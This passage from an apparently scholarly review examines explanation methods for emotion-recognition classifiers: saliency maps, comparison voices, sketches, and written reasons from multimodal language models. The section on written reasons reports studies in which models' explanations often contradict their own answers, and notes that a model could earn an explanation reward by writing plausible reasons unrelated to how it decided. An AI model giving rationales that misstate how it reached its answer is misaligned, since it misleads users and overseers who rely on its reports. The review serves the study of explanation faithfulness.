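The researchers recruited 175 people online and excluded 14 who had never pressed play. The other 161 were in five groups of about 32. Everyone practised on eight clips and learned the right answers, then labelled 16 more by dividing their confidence among eight emotions. The researchers measured how much confidence went to the correct emotion. Because they were making many comparisons, they counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below .005.

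| What people received | Compared with no explanation |
|---|---|
| Saliency bar | No improvement detected |
| Comparison voices | Some improvement, not significant (p = .016) |
| Comparison voices and cues | Clear improvement (p = .0007) |
| Comparison voices, cues and saliency bar | No improvement detected |

The last row is surprising. Zhang and Lim conclude that adding saliency cancelled the benefit of the other two explanations, perhaps by distracting people. It may have, but these tests compare each group only with the group that had no explanation, not the last two groups with each other, and a group of 32 can be too small to show a real benefit. People still rated all three explanations together as helpful, so their ratings were again a poor guide to their performance.

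The bar also failed for a simpler reason. It showed people when to listen but not what to listen for. In a smaller study where 14 people talked through their reasoning, one thought the colours showed the rise and fall of the speaker's tone.

It is less clear that the voices and cues explained the classifier. Zhang and Lim used only recordings that the classifier had labelled correctly, so a participant who named the right emotion also named the classifier's output. One participant said he narrowed the emotions down to a few, listened to those clips and picked the closest match, which would work equally well without a classifier. If the classifier had labelled an angry voice as happy, the comparison clips would still have helped him to hear the anger, which was not the classifier's output.

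The system can also reach its answer without using the cues, because the part that makes the final decision receives both the cue differences and a summary from the original network. That network was right 79.5% of the time by itself, and the final decision was right 78.5% of the time. So the system did not need the cues to recognise the emotion. A user told that it answered "sad" because the voice was quieter may have learned something about sad voices but little about the system.

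### Sketches

Lim's group later turned to drawings. SketchXplain, which Zhang and colleagues presented in June 2026, reduces a photograph of a face to 24 pen strokes meant to show why the classifier chose its label. It begins with a concept bottleneck that estimates 12 action units, and it makes a Grad-CAM map for each one. Another network extracts fine lines from the photograph, including wrinkles. The system places its first strokes on the lines in the hottest regions, then adjusts them 1,000 times to make this quantity smaller:

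$$L = -\cos(z_s, z_x) - 0.1\cos(z_s, z_y) + 0.01\,\kappa$$

The vectors $z_s$, $z_x$ and $z_y$ represent the sketch, the photographic detail and the name of the predicted expression. They come from CLIP, a separate model that places pictures and words in a common space. The quantity $\kappa$ penalises wobbly lines. The middle term pulls the drawing towards the predicted label. The pull is weak, and the system switches it off for the last 30% of the adjustments, but it can still make a face classified as "sad" look a little sadder than it was. If the label was wrong, the sketch may make the mistake look reasonable.

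Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the sketching adds "extra pathways to rationalize beyond the scope of the original prediction model". A sketch may therefore contain a line that did not affect the classifier's decision.

In the main SketchXplain experiment, 176 people each saw 72 pictures for a fraction of a second, mostly 33 to 167 milliseconds, and chose one of six expressions for each. Each picture was a photograph, a saliency map, a photograph with the less important parts masked, or one of three kinds of line drawing. People were worst at recognising the predicted expression from saliency maps, the only format for which more viewing time did not help. At 33 milliseconds, they did better with SketchXplain's drawings than with the photograph itself (p = .007). With more time, they also recalled more of the relevant action units from these drawings than from any other format except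 the photograph.

The comparison put saliency maps at a severe disadvantage, so their poor result is weaker evidence against them than it looks. Zhang and colleagues showed the maps without the photograph, to isolate what each explanation contributed. Nobody could read an expression from the few coloured blobs that remained on an empty background, and few products would display them that way. People did better with the masked photographs, which left part of the face visible.

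The task also measured communication, not understanding of the model. A footnote explains that participants had to recognise the expression the picture conveyed, not predict the classifier's answer. Any clear drawing of a smile will communicate "happy", regardless of how the label was chosen. Even a simple outline traced from facial landmarks, which contains nothing from the classifier, beat the photograph at 33 milliseconds (p < .0011).

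Interviews with 19 other people suggest that sketches can be useful. One participant had not noticed certain lines on a face until the drawing emphasised them. Regardless of format, participants often pointed at or drew on parts of the face when they could not put a cue into words, which Zhang and colleagues take as a reason to explain with sketches. But participants also used the pictures to confirm what they already believed. One, looking at a masked photograph, said, "I should be correct since I see the curvy mouth". The bottleneck underneath often detected facial movements wrongly, with an average F1 score of 0.60, and a neatly drawn wrinkle does not show whether the detection was right. Zhang and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether sketches help people find errors.

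### Written reasons

Multimodal language models take in pictures, sound and text, and can answer in sentences. Asked about a video, one might write that the woman has a slight smile and a gentle voice, so she is probably happy. This seems to give what a saliency map lacks, since it names the evidence and connects it to the label. Many of these models also write their reasons before they answer, so the answer could in principle follow from the reasons.

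A model's written explanation often does not match its answer. Rha, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Emotion-Coherent Reasoning for Multimodal LLMs via Emotional Rationale Verifier*, had a language model read only the explanations and name the emotion each one described, then compared this with the original model's answer. For R1-Omni, an emotion model trained by reinforcement learning, the two agreed in 48% of cases on one collection of videos and 52% on another. In one example, the model described a woman who looked surprised or confused, then correctly answered "happy".

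Training seems to be part of the cause. The table shows three versions of the same small model on MAFW, a collection of videos with 11 emotion labels.

| Training | Correct answers | Explanation matches the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with written explanations | 39.0% | 70.7% |
| Also rewarded for correct answers | 56.8% | 41.0% |
| Also rewarded for explanations that fit the correct emotion | 57.5% | 68.6% |

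When the reward depended only on the answer, the answers improved but the explanations matched them less often. Rha and colleagues' additional reward restored the match without reducing accuracy. These models have half a billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026, whose explanations probably contradict their answers less often. In Rha and colleagues' own model with 7 billion parameters, the match was somewhat better, at 55% without the extra reward and 73% with it.

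But an explanation that agrees with the model's answer can still be wrong about what produced that answer. The new reward went to sentences that suited the correct emotion. It did not depend on whether the smile was in the video, or whether the model would have answered differently without it. A model could earn the reward by writing about smiles whenever it was going to answer "happy". A network trained to highlight the mouth in its saliency maps has the same problem. Twenty people who rated some of the explanations scored the new ones only slightly higher, at an average of 3.52 out of 5 compared with 3.42 for the others.

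#### Removing the evidence

*Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* describes a more direct test. In that system, a network estimates the action units, a second part calculates the emotion from them, and a small language model writes the reasons. The researchers could therefore set one action unit to zero and regenerate the text. If the text is faithful, a reason that depended on that action unit should disappear.

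When the system lost all trace of a facial movement, a language model that had simply learned to name the active action units (facial movements) stopped mentioning that movement 6% of the time. The model had learned which movements usually go with which emotion and kept naming them. If it had explained that a face was happy because of its raised lip corners, it would usually have given the same explanation after the system had lost all trace of the lip corners.

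The researchers then made it very hard for the language model to name an action unit with a low score. The removed movement now disappeared from the text 62% of the time, averaged over five runs. Some of the remaining failures occurred because the text had never mentioned the movement. Written reasons can therefore be made much more faithful, but this required restricting what the model could write, and the result was a short text from a template.

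They also tested the system on pain, where the right answer is known because a formula defines the score:

$$\text{PSPI} = \text{AU4} + \max(\text{AU6},\text{AU7}) + \max(\text{AU9},\text{AU10}) + \text{AU43}$$

Without special training, the action units the system relied on hardly overlapped with the six in the formula (0.08, where 1 is complete agreement). Training it to respond to those six and ignore the others raised the overlap to 0.57 on people who were not in the training data, but lowered its AUC for detecting pain from 0.83 to 0.79. Because the training objective specified which action units to use, the higher overlap shows that the training generalized to new faces, not that the system discovered anything about pain. When the researchers trained an emotion version on scrambled rules, it followed those too, so an explanation can describe the system accurately and still be wrong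 about faces.

EmoLA, a published model that also generates text about action units, had a more basic problem. It listed an average of 4.5 action units per picture, but only about half were present.

#### What researchers check

Research on written reasons is growing quickly, but most of the checks do not involve removing the evidence. The survey *Multimodal Emotion Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) has a category for explanation and hallucination, but for several systems in that category it lists only how often they recognise the emotion. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes newer methods that check whether the model perceived the cues correctly, whether the reasoning is valid, or whether it agrees with the answer. Failing any of these checks is a good reason to distrust a text, but it could pass all three and still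 leave out the background music that decided the answer.

Fluent text, like a plausible map, can therefore convince readers without showing how the network reached its label, and in one respect the problem is worse. A gradient map is at least computed from the network that gave the answer, whereas a written explanation is another output of that network and may have no connection to how it chose the label. Text also leaves the reader less to fill in. Someone who sees the mouth highlighted in red may wonder what about it mattered, but "her lip corners are raised" seems to answer that question.

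The same precision makes a written explanation easier to disprove. If a model's explanation is that it answered "happy" because of the raised lip corners, anyone with an image editor can lower them and check whether the answer changes. There is no comparable test for a red region on a saliency map, because it doesn't specify which change to the face should alter the answer.

### The formats compared

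None of these studies compared all the formats on the same test. The table relates their results to the three abilities that a person who understands a classifier should have.

| Explanation | Predicting the output on a new input | Noticing when the model is wrong | Saying what change would alter the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | No benefit detected for faces | No benefit detected for faces | Marks a place but no change |
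| Action units in words | Helped, perhaps by hinting at the label | Helped, with the same doubt | Unknown |
| Concept bottleneck | Unknown | Unknown | Users can change a concept and watch the label, but leakage may distort the result |
| Comparison voices with cues | Helped, but only with correct outputs | Not tested | Not tested, because the voices were real recordings |
| Sketch | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
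| Written reasons | Unknown | Unknown | Makes checkable claims, which may be false |

The formats that helped people most were action units described in words and comparison voices with cues. Both describe properties that a person can recognise, such as a wrinkled nose or a louder voice, which is a reasonable ground for preferring them to a heatmap. But people may have done better in both cases because the explanation helped them guess the emotion, and neither study can rule this out.

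The gaps also exist outside emotion recognition. In *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) reviewed 55 publications from 2020 to early 2024 on explaining attention-based models, most of which combined several kinds of input. They found that researchers' evaluations of the explanations were largely unsystematic.

A fair comparison would use one classifier that is wrong on half of the faces, as in Nahulanthran and colleagues' study, and give each group of participants a different explanation format. A control group would get an explanation that only hints at the label, such as an outline drawing of the predicted expression. After predicting the classifier's outputs, participants would see an edited version of each face, with the brows lowered or the lamp switched off, and say whether the output had changed. If a group did better than the control group on both the misclassified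 and the edited faces, its participants would have learned something about the classifier that they could not get from the label.
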